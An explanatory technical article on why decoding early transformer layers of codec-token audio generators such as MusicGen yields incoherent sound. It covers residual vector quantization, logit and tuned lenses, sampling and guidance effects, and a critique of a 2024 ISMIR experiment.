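# Why early layers of codec-token music and speech generators decode to incoherent audio

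## How these generators make sound, and how an early layer is decoded

Many music and speech generators produce sound in two steps. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large text models, outputs a long sequence of whole numbers, and a second network turns them into a waveform. The numbers are the codes of a neural audio codec, which consists of an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder trained together to turn audio into discrete codes and back. MusicGen, an open music generator that Meta released in 2023, works this way.

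A transformer computes in successive layers, and the smallest MusicGen has 24. A researcher can take the network's internal state after any layer, convert it to codes as though it came from the last layer, and listen to the result. With a text model, the same procedure often yields a readable guess at the next word. Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Inner Mechanisms of Large Generative Music Models*, tried the procedure on MusicGen and found some of the outputs distorted and disorganized.

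At least four things could make the decoded audio incoherent. The map from hidden states to codes may work only for the last layer. Codecs describe each moment of sound with a rough code and several corrections, and the network may not determine the corrections until its later layers. Some generators spread the codes for one moment over several prediction steps, so a single state contributes to several moments. And if wrong codes go back into the network as input, every later prediction builds on those errors. Telling these causes apart requires a fairly exact account of how a waveform becomes a hidden state and how a hidden state becomes a waveform.

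### From waveform to codes

A 32 kHz recording contains 32,000 numbers, called samples, per second. MusicGen's codec is a version of EnCodec, a convolutional network whose encoder moves along the recording in steps of 640 samples. This gives 50 frames per second, where a frame is a 20-millisecond slice of audio. For each frame, the encoder outputs a vector of real numbers, and the quantizer replaces that vector with four codes. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MusicGen, used four codebooks of 2,048 entries each. A codebook is a table of vectors, and a code is the row number of the entry the quantizer picked. The rows are in no particular order, so rows 17 and 18 need not represent similar sounds.

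Four codes with 2,048 options each allow about 17.6 trillion combinations, yet the four tables hold only 8,192 vectors between them. The saving comes from residual vector quantization (RVQ), in which each codebook encodes the error left by the codebooks before it. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, give the procedure in three equations. For one frame vector $e$ and codebooks $C^{(1)}, \dots, C^{(Q)}$ they read:

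$$
r^{(0)} = e, \qquad z^{(q)} = \arg\min_k \lVert r^{(q-1)} - C^{(q)}_k \rVert_2, \qquad r^{(q)} = r^{(q-1)} - C^{(q)}_{z^{(q)}}
$$

The residual $r$ is the part of the vector still unaccounted for. At the start it is the whole vector. At each stage $q$ the quantizer finds the codebook entry nearest to the current residual, records its row number as the code $z^{(q)}$, and subtracts the entry. What remains goes to the next stage. To undo the process one looks up the chosen entries and adds them:

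$$
\hat{e} = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} C^{(q)}_{z^{(q)}}
$$

For example, suppose we encode the single number 0.83 with three codebooks of three entries each.

| Stage | Residual coming in | Codebook | Nearest entry | Residual left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.3, 0, 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The entries sum to 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is off from the original by 0.03. The first entry alone is off by 0.17, and the first two together by 0.13. This is why engineers call codes from the first codebooks coarse and codes from the later ones, which correct them, fine. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe the stack in musical terms as a sketch followed by finer and finer corrections, and a decoder can still render the sketch if the last corrections are missing.

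The example also shows that the best entry in a later codebook depends on the earlier choices. The entry −0.3 is a good choice only because the first stage overshot. Had the first stage picked 0, the residual would have stayed at 0.83, and the other two codebooks could have added at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Copet and colleagues note more generally that codes from different codebooks are not independent, and that the first codebook is the most important.

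MusicGen's codec thus turns one second of music into 50 × 4 = 200 codes, and a 30-second clip into 6,000. The codec decoder then computes a waveform from the summed vectors of successive frames. Engineers train the codec on real recordings, separately from the transformer, with a loss that compares the decoded sound with the original. During this training, the decoder receives only combinations of codes that came from real audio, so most of the 17.6 trillion combinations never occur.

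### From codes to the next codes

The transformer continues a sequence of codes. It looks up each code of the latest step in an embedding table, one table per codebook, and adds the resulting vectors together. These tables belong to the transformer and are separate from the codec's codebooks, and the two networks share only the row numbers. In the smallest MusicGen, the vectors have 1,024 components. The transformer then adds a vector that encodes the position in the sequence.

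The sum enters the first layer. Each layer of MusicGen contains a self-attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, a cross-attention block, which brings in the text prompt, and a fully connected block, which widens the vector to four times its size and narrows it again. None of these blocks replaces the vector. Each computes an update, and the network adds the update to what was there before. For a whole layer $\ell$ this gives

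$$
h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)
$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector entering the layer and $F_\ell$ stands for everything the layer adds. The vector that the transformer holds at one position after a given layer is a hidden state, and interpretability researchers call the running sum through all the layers the residual stream. (The word "residual" has nothing to do with the residuals of the codec. In the codec it means a leftover error, in the transformer an added update.)

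The output heads follow the last layer. MusicGen has one head for each codebook, and each head linearly maps the hidden state's 1,024 components to 2,048 scores, one for each codebook entry. The model converts the scores to probabilities and samples a code from them. Copet and colleagues sample only from the 250 highest-scoring entries. They also apply classifier-free guidance, which generally means computing predictions with and without the text prompt and pushing the result further toward the prompt.

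MusicGen staggers the four codes of each frame over successive steps, which is called a delay pattern, but it is simpler to picture the four heads producing them all in one step, as in the parallel pattern. In both patterns, the drawn codes become the input of the next step, and the loop continues until the clip is long enough. The codec decoder runs only after the loop ends. Hugging Face's *MusicGen* documentation describes the same two stages, in which the transformer predicts audio codes and an audio compression model such as EnCodec recovers the waveform.

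Training works on recordings that the codec has already converted to codes. The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{s} \sum_{(q,n) \in P_s} \log p_\theta\!\left(z^{(q)}_n \mid z_{<s}, c\right)
$$

Here $P_s$ is the set of codes due at step $s$, $(q,n)$ indexes a codebook and a frame, $z_{<s}$ is the codes from all earlier steps, and $c$ is the text prompt. The earlier codes $z_{<s}$ come from the real recording, not from the model's own predictions. The output heads compute the probabilities from the last layer. Earlier layers affect the loss only through the layers above them, so no term in the formula directly trains a middle layer to produce output that the heads can decode.

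### Reading out a layer before the last

Because every layer adds to the same running vector, all hidden states have the same size, and an output head can take any of them as input. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this on the text model GPT-2 and described the outcome in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post that named the technique the logit lens ("logits" being the usual word for the scores before their conversion to probabilities). In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the formula is

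$$
\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U
$$

where LayerNorm rescales the vector in the same way as before the model's real output, and $W_U$ is the output head. The formula amounts to skipping all the remaining layers, or to pretending that each of their updates is zero.

On GPT-2 the results were surprisingly legible. *interpreting GPT* reports that some very early layers typically decode to nonsense, later ones to words of roughly the right kind, and still later ones to good guesses that the upper layers refine. The post suggests this works because each layer only adds to its input, which makes it easy to leave the vector in the same coordinate system, and because the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few large ones. These are tendencies, not guarantees. A network could in principle rotate its vectors at every layer, and a fixed output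 head could not then decode the middle layers coherently.

For a codec-token generator, the natural adaptation is to apply each output head to the early hidden state, obtain one code per codebook, and pass the codes to the codec decoder. These codes are an early-layer readout. The output heads are necessary because a codec decoder accepts only codes or the codebook vectors they stand for, not a raw hidden state. *Geometric Iterative Retrieval for Neural Audio Codec Resynthesis* (Schmidt-Traub, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes this last step for another codec, the Descript Audio Codec. A fixed projection turns the entry chosen from each codebook into a vector, the codec adds these vectors together, and a frozen decoder turns the sum into sound. A transformer's 1,024-component hidden state does not belong in that sum, because the transformer learned its coordinates in a different training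 run, for a different purpose.

The point needs stressing because the method that researchers carried over to MusicGen has a name that suggests otherwise. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, designed their technique for encoder-decoder transformers, such as translation and speech-recognition models. In these models one transformer, the encoder, processes the input, and a second, the decoder, writes the output while attending to the encoder's final hidden states. The DecoderLens gives the decoder the states of an earlier encoder layer:

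$$
\mathrm{DecoderLens}(w, i) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i)\big)
$$

Here $w$ is the input, $i$ is the encoder layer, and $f$ is the normalization that usually precedes the decoder. The method requires no training. The decoder produces a complete sentence from each layer because a translation model's decoder normally takes encoder hidden states as input.

A codec decoder does not take a transformer's hidden states as input. When Vélez Vásquez and colleagues applied the DecoderLens to MusicGen, they described extracting representations from each layer and mapping them to audio with the EnCodec decoder. They do not mention an output head, but some step of that kind must have converted the representations into input EnCodec accepts. This inference from the architecture implies that a DecoderLens on MusicGen is a logit lens with a codec decoder attached, and so has the known weaknesses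 of the logit lens.

### Why the untrained readout can fail in any transformer

Training fits the output head only to the last layer's hidden states, so any fit to an earlier layer's states is by chance.

As a toy example, suppose that one component of the last hidden state equals 6 when code A should come next and 4 when code B should, and that the head scores A above B whenever this component exceeds 5. If the upper layers always add 5 to the component, whatever the music, then its value at an earlier layer is 1 for A and −1 for B. These values fully distinguish A from B, but both are below 5, so the head always selects B. Adding 5 before applying the head would completely repair the readout without changing the layer.

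Belrose and colleagues identify this problem and two others in real text models. As in the toy case, updates that are far from zero on average give the head inputs unlike anything in its training. A few components of the hidden state also have a very large variance, and these components differ from layer to layer. Even among the remaining components, the statistical relations drift steadily with depth, often with a sharp change at the last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Its average distribution over the vocabulary differed from that of the last layer by about 4 to 5 bits at most depths, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large model of the same family. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the readout at more than half of the layers often returned the input token.

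Their remedy is the tuned lens. For each layer they fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that translate the early state into the form that the head can use:

$$
\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)
$$

The vector corrects constant offsets, like the missing 5 above, and the matrix corrects changes of coordinate system. The model stays frozen. Fitting minimizes the difference between the readout's probabilities and those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues argue that fitting to the true next token instead could lead the translator to learn things the model has not. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text far better at all depths.

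A trained readout decodes an early layer through a head or translating map fitted to that layer, and the tuned lens is the cleanest example. For a model like MusicGen, the translator would need about one million weights per layer, against some eight million for four new output heads. Unlike in text models, one would also have to choose between a single translator and a separate one for each codebook. A single translator would have to serve the heads for coarse and fine codes at once, whereas separate translators could show whether the information for one codebook becomes available at an earlier layer than the information for another.

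*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the effect of an unfitted head can be. The paper aimed to save computing time by having text models answer from a middle layer. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. On Wikipedia text, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 4.32 at its last layer and 1,900 at layer 16 of 32. After further training with a loss that applied the same head to every layer, perplexity at the middle layer fell to 8.12, and the last layer was as good as before. For Llama 3 8B, the same training reduced middle-layer perplexity from about 110,000 to 12.2. Llama 3 had four times as much training text as Llama 2, and the paper attributes its worse middle layers to that longer training. Llama 3 is nevertheless the stronger model, so an unreadable middle layer is not a sign of a bad model.

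The tuned lens does not change the model, so a good readout means that the information was in the original hidden state. LayerSkip changes the layers as well as the head. Its middle layer predicts well partly because it was trained to do so with the new loss, so the result does not show how much information the original layer contained.

All of this evidence comes from text. The mechanism, a head fitted to one layer and applied to another, does not depend on what the tokens represent, so there is no obvious reason why it would not also affect audio models. It is enough to explain some bad readouts, but only a trained readout on a music model could show how much of the noise in a decoded layer it accounts for.

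### What the context contains

A hidden state depends on all the codes that came before it, so a researcher's choice of those codes also affects what one hears. Descriptions of experiments sometimes leave this choice implicit.

In a teacher-forced readout, the context holds real codes or codes that the full model has generated. The researcher records the early layer's prediction at every step but doesn't add it to the context. In a free-running readout, the early layer's own codes go back in as context. This is what happens when a system exits early to save time, because the upper layers never run and the early layer's codes are the only ones available.

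The table below follows both over three steps, with made-up codes from a single codebook. The full model would produce 5, 9, 2.

| Step | Full model | Teacher-forced context | Teacher-forced readout | Free-running context | Free-running readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | start | 7 | start | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | start, 5 | 9 | start, 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | start, 5, 9 | 4 | start, 7, 1 | 8 |

At step 1 the contexts are the same, so both readouts give 7, which is wrong. In the teacher-forced column, the correct code, 5, enters the context anyway, and the layer predicts step 2 correctly. In the free-running column, the 7 enters the context, so the layer has to continue a sequence that the full model did not generate, and it gives 1, which is also wrong. By step 3 the context contains two wrong codes, and the prediction is even less related to the original piece.

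Code 1 may be a reasonable one to follow 7. Two good continuations of a piece can differ at every step, so after the first divergence, comparing the free-running codes with the full model's one by one is no longer a fair test. One has to judge the sound itself. Teacher-forced readouts do allow the code-by-code comparison. They also take less compute, because one pass of the full model supplies hidden states for every layer, while a free-running readout needs a separate generation for each layer.

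Text generated from an early layer can be incoherent when the model feeds each token back in as input. When Elhoushi and colleagues decoded an unmodified Llama 2 7B from layer 20 of 32, a request for code produced a few unrelated fragments and then the word "bridge" over and over. At the middle layer of Llama 2 13B, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 55.2% to 49.2%, while accuracy on NaturalQuestions, where the model must write out an answer, fell from 31.5% to 0.6%. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that a mistake in one token compounds as the model generates later ones. They also note that a multiple-choice question has two or four options, while free writing has thousands. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

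Two experiments on the same layer of the same model could also sound quite different solely because they use different rules for picking codes. If an early layer's scores for a codebook are nearly equal, sampling from the top 250 codes is close to picking among them uniformly at random, which will add noise to the decoded sound. Always taking the highest-scoring code avoids this randomness, but may return the same code repeatedly if the head is biased.

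### A wrong word and a wrong sound

In text, each token is a word or a piece of one, so people can read it in any context, even when the logit lens decodes a GPT-2 layer to the wrong token. Where the true continuation of "aut" was "oregressive", a middle layer decoded to "oreceptor". Even "bridge bridge bridge" consists of correctly spelled English. A reader can see at once that the word is wrong, and often what kind of mistake it is.

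A single code in an RVQ stack is not independent in the way a text token is. *Stack-and-Delay* (2023), a paper on prediction patterns for music models, notes that a stack of hierarchical tokens represents each segment of audio, where text would have one token. The codec decoder receives the sum of the stack, so the listener hears a frame's right and wrong codes together. Suppose that each of four codes is correct 90% of the time and, as a simplification, that errors are independent, though in practice they are not. All four codes are then correct in about 66% of frames, so at 50 frames per second, about 17 frames each second contain at least one wrong code. A text model with 90% accuracy would get one word in ten wrong, and most readers could still follow the text.

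Errors also differ in size. In the earlier example, 0.83 was coded as 1, −0.3 and 0.1. If only the third entry becomes 0, the sum is 0.7, which is slightly too low. If only the first becomes 0, the sum is −0.2, because the other two entries still correct for a value that is gone. Schmidt-Traub and colleagues point out that the usual training loss penalizes every wrong codebook entry equally, however far it is from the right one. In their listening test, adding fine codes from a model trained with that loss made the audio sound worse than leaving them out.

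The decoders differ too. Langedijk and colleagues found that the decoder of a small logic-solving transformer still wrote variables and truth values in the correct order when they fed it random noise. Such a decoder is itself a language model and supplies the form of the output even when the input has no content, so a DecoderLens on text can produce orderly output from an empty layer. A codec decoder only reproduces the sound the vectors specify, and its design gives little reason to expect that it would turn a bad stack into a plausible tune. An early layer of a music model may therefore hold a fair amount of correct information about the next frame, perhaps even the right coarse code, and still decode to noise.

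## The 2024 experiment that decoded every layer of MusicGen

Only one published experiment appears to have decoded the layers of a music generator with several codebooks into sound. Vélez Vásquez and three colleagues at the University of Amsterdam presented it in November 2024 at ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval. They wanted to learn where in MusicGen the sound of an instrument or a genre forms. The incoherent audio was a difficulty they ran into along the way, so the experiment provides limited evidence about its causes.

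### The clips and the classifier

The researchers used MusicGen-small, which has 300 million parameters and 24 layers. They wrote 100 prompts for each of ten categories: four instruments (guitar, piano, trumpet and violin) and six genres (classical, jazz, pop, rock, hip hop and electronic dance music, or EDM). All the prompts followed one template: "Compose a [MOOD] [GENRE] piece with a [INSTRUMENT] melody. Use a [TEMPO] tempo." Every prompt therefore included both an instrument and a genre, whichever category it was written for.

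For each prompt, the researchers decoded one four-second clip (200 frames, or 800 codes) from each layer. They left MusicGen's other settings at their defaults. They used a classifier to score all 24,000 clips, which total almost 27 hours of sound.

The classifier's developers trained it on AudioSet, a collection of labelled sounds, and it was among the best entries in a 2021 contest for audio models. It scores each clip on 527 classes, including instruments, genres, speech and environmental noise. Copet and colleagues used a classifier by the same developers to evaluate MusicGen's finished music. Decoded middle layers are a more unusual input than finished music, and Vélez Vásquez and colleagues do not report how the classifier ranks its classes when given plain noise from a codec decoder.

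### How the recognizability score works

For each category the researchers marked a few of the 527 classes as relevant. For trumpet prompts, these were "Trumpet" and "Brass Instrument". They then measured how close to the top of the classifier's ranking the relevant classes came. Their measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), comes from research on search engines, where it rewards a search engine for placing useful results first. They describe it in words. The usual formula, for classes that are either relevant or not, is

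$$
\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{527} \mathrm{rel}_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{R} 1/\log_2(i+1)}
$$

where $i$ is a rank, $\mathrm{rel}_i$ is 1 if the class at that rank is relevant and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the number of relevant classes. The numerator adds up a weight for every relevant class, and the weight shrinks further down the ranking. The denominator is the same sum for a perfect ranking, so the highest possible score is 1.

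Suppose the classifier hears a clip from a trumpet prompt and returns these five classes first:

| Rank | Class | Relevant | Weight at this rank | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech | no | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | Trumpet | yes | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 3 | Noise | no | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | Piano | no | 0.431 | 0 |
| 5 | Brass Instrument | yes | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The contributions sum to 1.018. A perfect ranking would put the two relevant classes at ranks 1 and 2, for a sum of 1.631, so the score is 1.018 / 1.631 = 0.62. The clip scores fairly well even though the classifier ranked speech first and noise third. NDCG measures whether a concept is recognizable, so a badly distorted clip can still score well.

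Even a random ranking also scores above zero. Applying the formula to all 527 classes in random order gives an average score of about 0.14 for a category with one relevant class and about 0.25 for a category with six. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues gave EDM six relevant classes (among them techno, dubstep and house music) but gave classical, pop and hip hop one each. EDM would therefore score higher than classical music even if the clips contained no information about the prompt. Readers can compare one category's scores across layers, but comparing the heights of two categories' curves is risky.

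### What the researchers measured and heard

They numbered the layers from 0 to 23 and averaged the scores over the prompts in each category.

| Prompts | Most layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar, piano, trumpet, violin | Roughly flat over layers 0 to 19 | Gradual rise over layers 20 to 23 |
| Classical, jazz, pop, rock, hip hop | Flat | Slight rise at the last layer |
| EDM | High | Gradual decline |

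The chart's scale runs from about 0.2 to 0.5, far below a perfect score of 1. When a category has one relevant class, a score of 0.2 means that class ranked 31st, and 0.5 means it ranked 3rd.

Vélez Vásquez and colleagues conclude from the instrument curves that MusicGen gradually builds up its representation of an instrument and that the final layers are crucial, but the curves allow another interpretation. The readout of layer 23 is the model's normal output, so every curve has to end at the full model's score. Over layers 0 to 19, the score would be flat whether the hidden states contained nothing about the instrument or contained a great deal that the output heads could not decode.

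The researchers listened to the clips and noted instances of distortion and disorganization. They do not report how many clips they heard, and they did not have listeners rate the distortion layer by layer because they considered a listening study too costly at this stage. Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues write in *Exploring the Inner Workings of Large Generative Music Models*, a set of slides about the work, that the intermediate layers are challenging to decode "except for the last couple".

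### Why the middle layers sounded like dance music

The EDM curve is the odd one out, and the researchers offer two explanations for it.

The first is a bias in the model. They believe that EDM makes up a disproportionate share of MusicGen's training data, and that most layers may have become tuned to produce EDM-like music, with only the final layer adding the genre from the prompt. There is little evidence that EDM is overrepresented. Copet and colleagues trained MusicGen on 20,000 hours of licensed music, most of it instrumental tracks from the stock libraries Pond5 and ShutterStock. They acknowledge a larger proportion of western-style music, but their description of the data and its limits gives no figure for EDM.

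Alternatively, the clips may sound like EDM only because the decoding went wrong. Training fits the output heads to the last layer, so they would turn unfamiliar states from earlier layers into badly chosen codes, which the codec decoder would turn into something harsh and electronic. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues attribute the sound to the EnCodec decoder, which they describe as trained to decode the final transformer layer. However, EnCodec's developers trained it on one-second pieces of recordings, and it never receives a transformer's hidden states.

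The shape of the curve seems to support the decoding explanation, although this is an inference that does not appear in the paper. According to the paper, the EDM curve comes from prompts that ask for EDM. If the final layers add the requested genre, the score should hold steady or rise there. Instead it falls, which means the classifier rates the full model's actual dance music as less typical of EDM than the middle layers' output. That would be expected if the middle layers score highly because of distortion that disappears as the decoding improves. The six relevant classes may explain part of the curve's height, but they cannot explain its decline. A defender of the bias explanation could reply that the prompts also name an instrument, and that a violin melody arriving in the last layers would make a clip sound less like techno.

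An easy test would be to give the EnCodec decoder random codes, with no transformer involved, and run the classifier on the resulting audio. If that audio also scores high for EDM, there is no need to assume that the transformer is biased toward dance music. The paper does not report such a test.

### The distance between layers

Vélez Vásquez and colleagues checked whether the hidden states of the early layers differ measurably from those of the last layer, as they should if this difference makes the early layers hard to decode. They ran MusicGen-small again on the same prompts, recorded the output of every layer, and averaged each layer's vectors over time. They computed the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the averages for every pair of layers, and averaged the results over 100 prompts. In the resulting matrix, the last layer is far from all the others. They show the matrices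 for guitar and EDM and report similar patterns for the remaining categories.

The result agrees with what Belrose and colleagues found in text models, where the hidden states often change sharply at the last layer. But the distance depends on the size of the vectors as well as their direction, and the output heads may be insensitive to size. MusicGen normalizes the vector before each block, and transformers of this type usually normalize it once more before the output heads. In its simplest form, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the components and divides by their standard deviation. The following vectors with two components show how far this can depart from distance:

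| Vector | Components | Distance from A | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 0 | (−1, 1) |
| B | (6, 8) | 5 | (−1, 1) |
| C | (4, 3) | 1.4 | (1, −1) |

An output head would receive the same input from A and B even though they are far apart, and opposite inputs from A and C even though they are close. A large distance between two layers may therefore mean only that one has longer vectors. Measuring the angle between the vectors, or the distance after normalization, would have removed this ambiguity.

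Averaging over time discards even more. Suppose one component of a layer runs 1, 9, 1, 9 over four steps, while in another layer it stays at 5. Both average 5, so they would count as equal in the matrix, although only the first contains information about timing. MusicGen's codes change 50 times per second, and the average removes this variation.

Any constant offset between layers remains after averaging, and such an offset is enough to ruin an untrained readout. The matrix therefore somewhat supports the idea that the output heads receive unsuitable input from earlier layers. It provides no evidence on whether those layers contain the right codes in some other form.

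The matrix and the scores also don't fully match. In the matrix, only the last layer is far from the others, but the instruments become more recognizable from layer 20 onward. If this distance determined how well a layer decodes, layers 20 to 22 should sound about as bad as layer 5. Some other change must cause the improvement, and a distance between averages is too crude to identify it.

### What the paper leaves open

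Vélez Vásquez and colleagues do not specify how they turned hidden states into codes. The conversion involves deciding whether to normalize the state, applying the four output heads, choosing a code from each head's scores, and realigning codes that the delay pattern has shifted. An error or an unusual choice at any of these steps would change the sound.

The output heads also make MusicGen's earliest layers harder to decode. GPT-2 uses the same table to convert tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into scores at the output, so a state that has barely changed since the input still decodes to a real word, usually the input word. MusicGen uses separate tables by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation, so nothing in this design makes a state close to the input produce sensible output scores, even for the input code.

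The paper also does not specify whether the readouts were free-running or teacher-forced, and either procedure would yield 100 clips per layer. If they were free-running, the early codes went back into the model, and a flat score over 20 layers might mean only that all 20 go wrong in the first few frames. With teacher forcing, a flat score would be much more informative, because it would have to come from the layer or from the way the researchers decoded it.

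The researchers scored only whole clips and did not check how often each codebook's code matched the full model's choice. The classifier's ranking therefore cannot distinguish a layer that gets the coarse code right and the three fine codes wrong from one that gets all four wrong. The paper links to the researchers' code, which may show how they decoded the states and whether they fed codes back, but scores per codebook would require new measurements.

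### How the default settings could make the codes random

The researchers kept MusicGen's default settings, which suit the last layer. Nobody appears to have measured how these settings affect early layers, so the following analysis is theoretical.

Meta's *Module audiocraft.models.musicgen*, the reference page for the model's code, lists the defaults. Besides sampling from the 250 highest-scoring entries, they include a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the scores as they are. The chance of drawing a code depends on its lead over the others. For a code that leads 249 equal competitors, it works out as follows:

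| Lead of the best code, in points | Chance of drawing it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 8 | 92% |

An early layer could thus rank the right code first at every step, but if its lead is only one point, sampling would pick that code only about once in a hundred draws. Even with a five-point lead in all four codebooks, all four codes would be right in only about 2% of frames, assuming independent draws. An untrained readout may well give small leads, because the heads respond to patterns that the upper layers have not yet added to the hidden state. If the researchers skipped the final normalization, shorter vectors in the early layers would shrink the scores further.

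Randomness does little harm in the full MusicGen because the codes it rates as likely mostly suit the music so far. There are many such codes. Copet and colleagues report a perplexity of 56.1 for the small model, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 56 equally likely codes. But when an early layer's scores are nearly flat, small accidental differences determine even which 250 entries are kept for sampling.

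Classifier-free guidance adds a second problem. With $c$ for the score with the text prompt, $u$ for the score without it, and the default weight of 3, the standard formula gives

$$
s = u + 3\,(c - u) = 3c - 2u
$$

At the last layer, the difference $c - u$ reflects what the prompt contributes, and tripling it makes the music follow the prompt more closely. At an early layer, the prompt may have had little effect yet, and the difference may be mostly readout error. Suppose code A scores 2.1 with the prompt and 2.0 without it, while code B scores 2.0 with the prompt and 2.1 without it. Guidance raises A to 2.3 and lowers B to 1.8, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.5.

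A constant offset shared by both passes goes through unchanged, because the weights 3 and −2 add up to 1. If the errors in the two passes are independent and of equal size, the combined error is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, times as large. Guidance can therefore turn flat scores into steep ones that favour arbitrary codes. The sound would be just as wrong as with nearly uniform sampling, but for a different reason.

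One could easily check both effects by turning guidance off, always taking the highest-scoring code, and seeing whether the early layers improve. Hugging Face notes that sampling gives significantly better results than taking the top code even for the full model, so a fair comparison would use the last layer, decoded the same way, as the reference. If the early layers got much closer to that reference, the settings would explain part of the noise in the original clips.

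### The proposed translator

Vélez Vásquez and colleagues suggest a remedy of their own. They propose training a single linear layer that maps intermediate representations to final-layer representations, and they cite the tuned lens as a precedent. Taken literally, the proposal is to find a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ that minimize

$$
\sum_t \lVert A_\ell h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell - h_{L,t} \rVert^2
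$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at step $t$ and $h_{L,t}$ is the state after the last layer. The tuned lens has a slightly different objective, since its training compares the output probabilities. The distinction could matter for MusicGen. Matching the vectors spends effort on every component in proportion to its variance, whether or not the output heads use it. Matching the probabilities concentrates on what affects the codes, and it can also weight each codebook separately.

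The proposal would take little compute. The 1,000 prompts of the original experiment yield about 200,000 pairs of hidden states per layer, and fitting each of the 1,024 output components requires 1,025 weights. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, which reduces the effective amount of data, but there would probably be enough for a first attempt. The translated states could then go through the usual heads and the codec decoder. If layer 12 produced a recognizable trumpet after translation, the distortion in the original clip would have come largely from the readout. Continued noise would be harder to interpret, because the information might be missing or present in a form that no linear map can recover.

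As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trained translator for MusicGen or a repeat of the experiment. The first author's publication list at the University of Amsterdam shows no follow-up. The *Our research* page of the researchers' institute, the ILLC, describes later work that adapted the logit lens to speech and studied speech generators such as Parler-TTS, but it mentions no new test on MusicGen. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) cites the experiment as a way to hear what each layer represents, but takes a different approach. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) lists probes, steering and feature extraction in its overview of research on music generators, but no trained lens. Interpretability researchers have left audio generators largely unexamined, according to *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026).

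The closest later experiments differ from the MusicGen experiment in important ways. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applies an untrained logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, a model that listens to audio, but decodes its hidden states to words rather than audio. It limits its claims to the middle layers on the grounds that early readouts are "noisy by construction". An undated forum post, *Interpy experiments on Qwen3-TTS*, describes an informal logit lens on a speech generator with 16 codebooks. Its author found that prompts about speaking style barely affect the early layers and have their largest effect around layers 13 to 20, but reports no audio decoded from any layer. *SPAR-K* (2026) studies early exit in spoken language models, where a middle layer supplies the next token to save computation. Its researchers knew of no earlier work on early exit in large models that generate speech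 tokens.

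## What a codec decoder does with missing or wrong codes

Every early-layer readout passes through the codec decoder, so the decoder's response to missing or wrong codes affects what a listener hears. Researchers can study that response without a generator by encoding a real recording, removing or changing some of its codes, decoding the result and comparing it with the original. Most of these tests use speech, and results from one codec may not hold for another because codecs differ.

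### Leaving out the fine codes

In *Exploring State-Space-Model based Language Model in Music Generation*, Lee, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) encoded MusicCaps, a collection of music clips with written descriptions, using the Descript Audio Codec (DAC), which has nine codebooks and about 86 frames per second. They rebuilt every clip nine times, from the first codebook alone, then from the first two, and so on up to all nine, and plotted two automatic scores against the number of codebooks.

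The first score, Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), compares two collections of audio. A pretrained network turns each clip into a vector of features, and FAD compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors in the two collections. Fang, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *AudioGAR*, give the formula:

$$
\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)
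$$

With a single feature, the distance reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the original clips have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the rebuilt clips have 4 and 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower distance is better. FAD never compares a clip with its original, so a codec that turned every piece into a different but equally well-recorded piece could get a good score.

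The second score uses CLAP, a pair of networks that convert audio and text into comparable vectors, trained so that a clip's vector is close to that of its description. The score is the similarity between the two vectors, and higher is better. A muffled recording of a sad piano piece can still match the words "sad piano piece", so the CLAP score mostly measures musical content, while FAD mostly measures sound quality.

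Lee, Hsieh and colleagues found that the first codebook alone retains a significant amount of semantic information, but higher audio quality requires more codebooks. They then trained a small music generator on only the first codebook, accepting the loss of fidelity.

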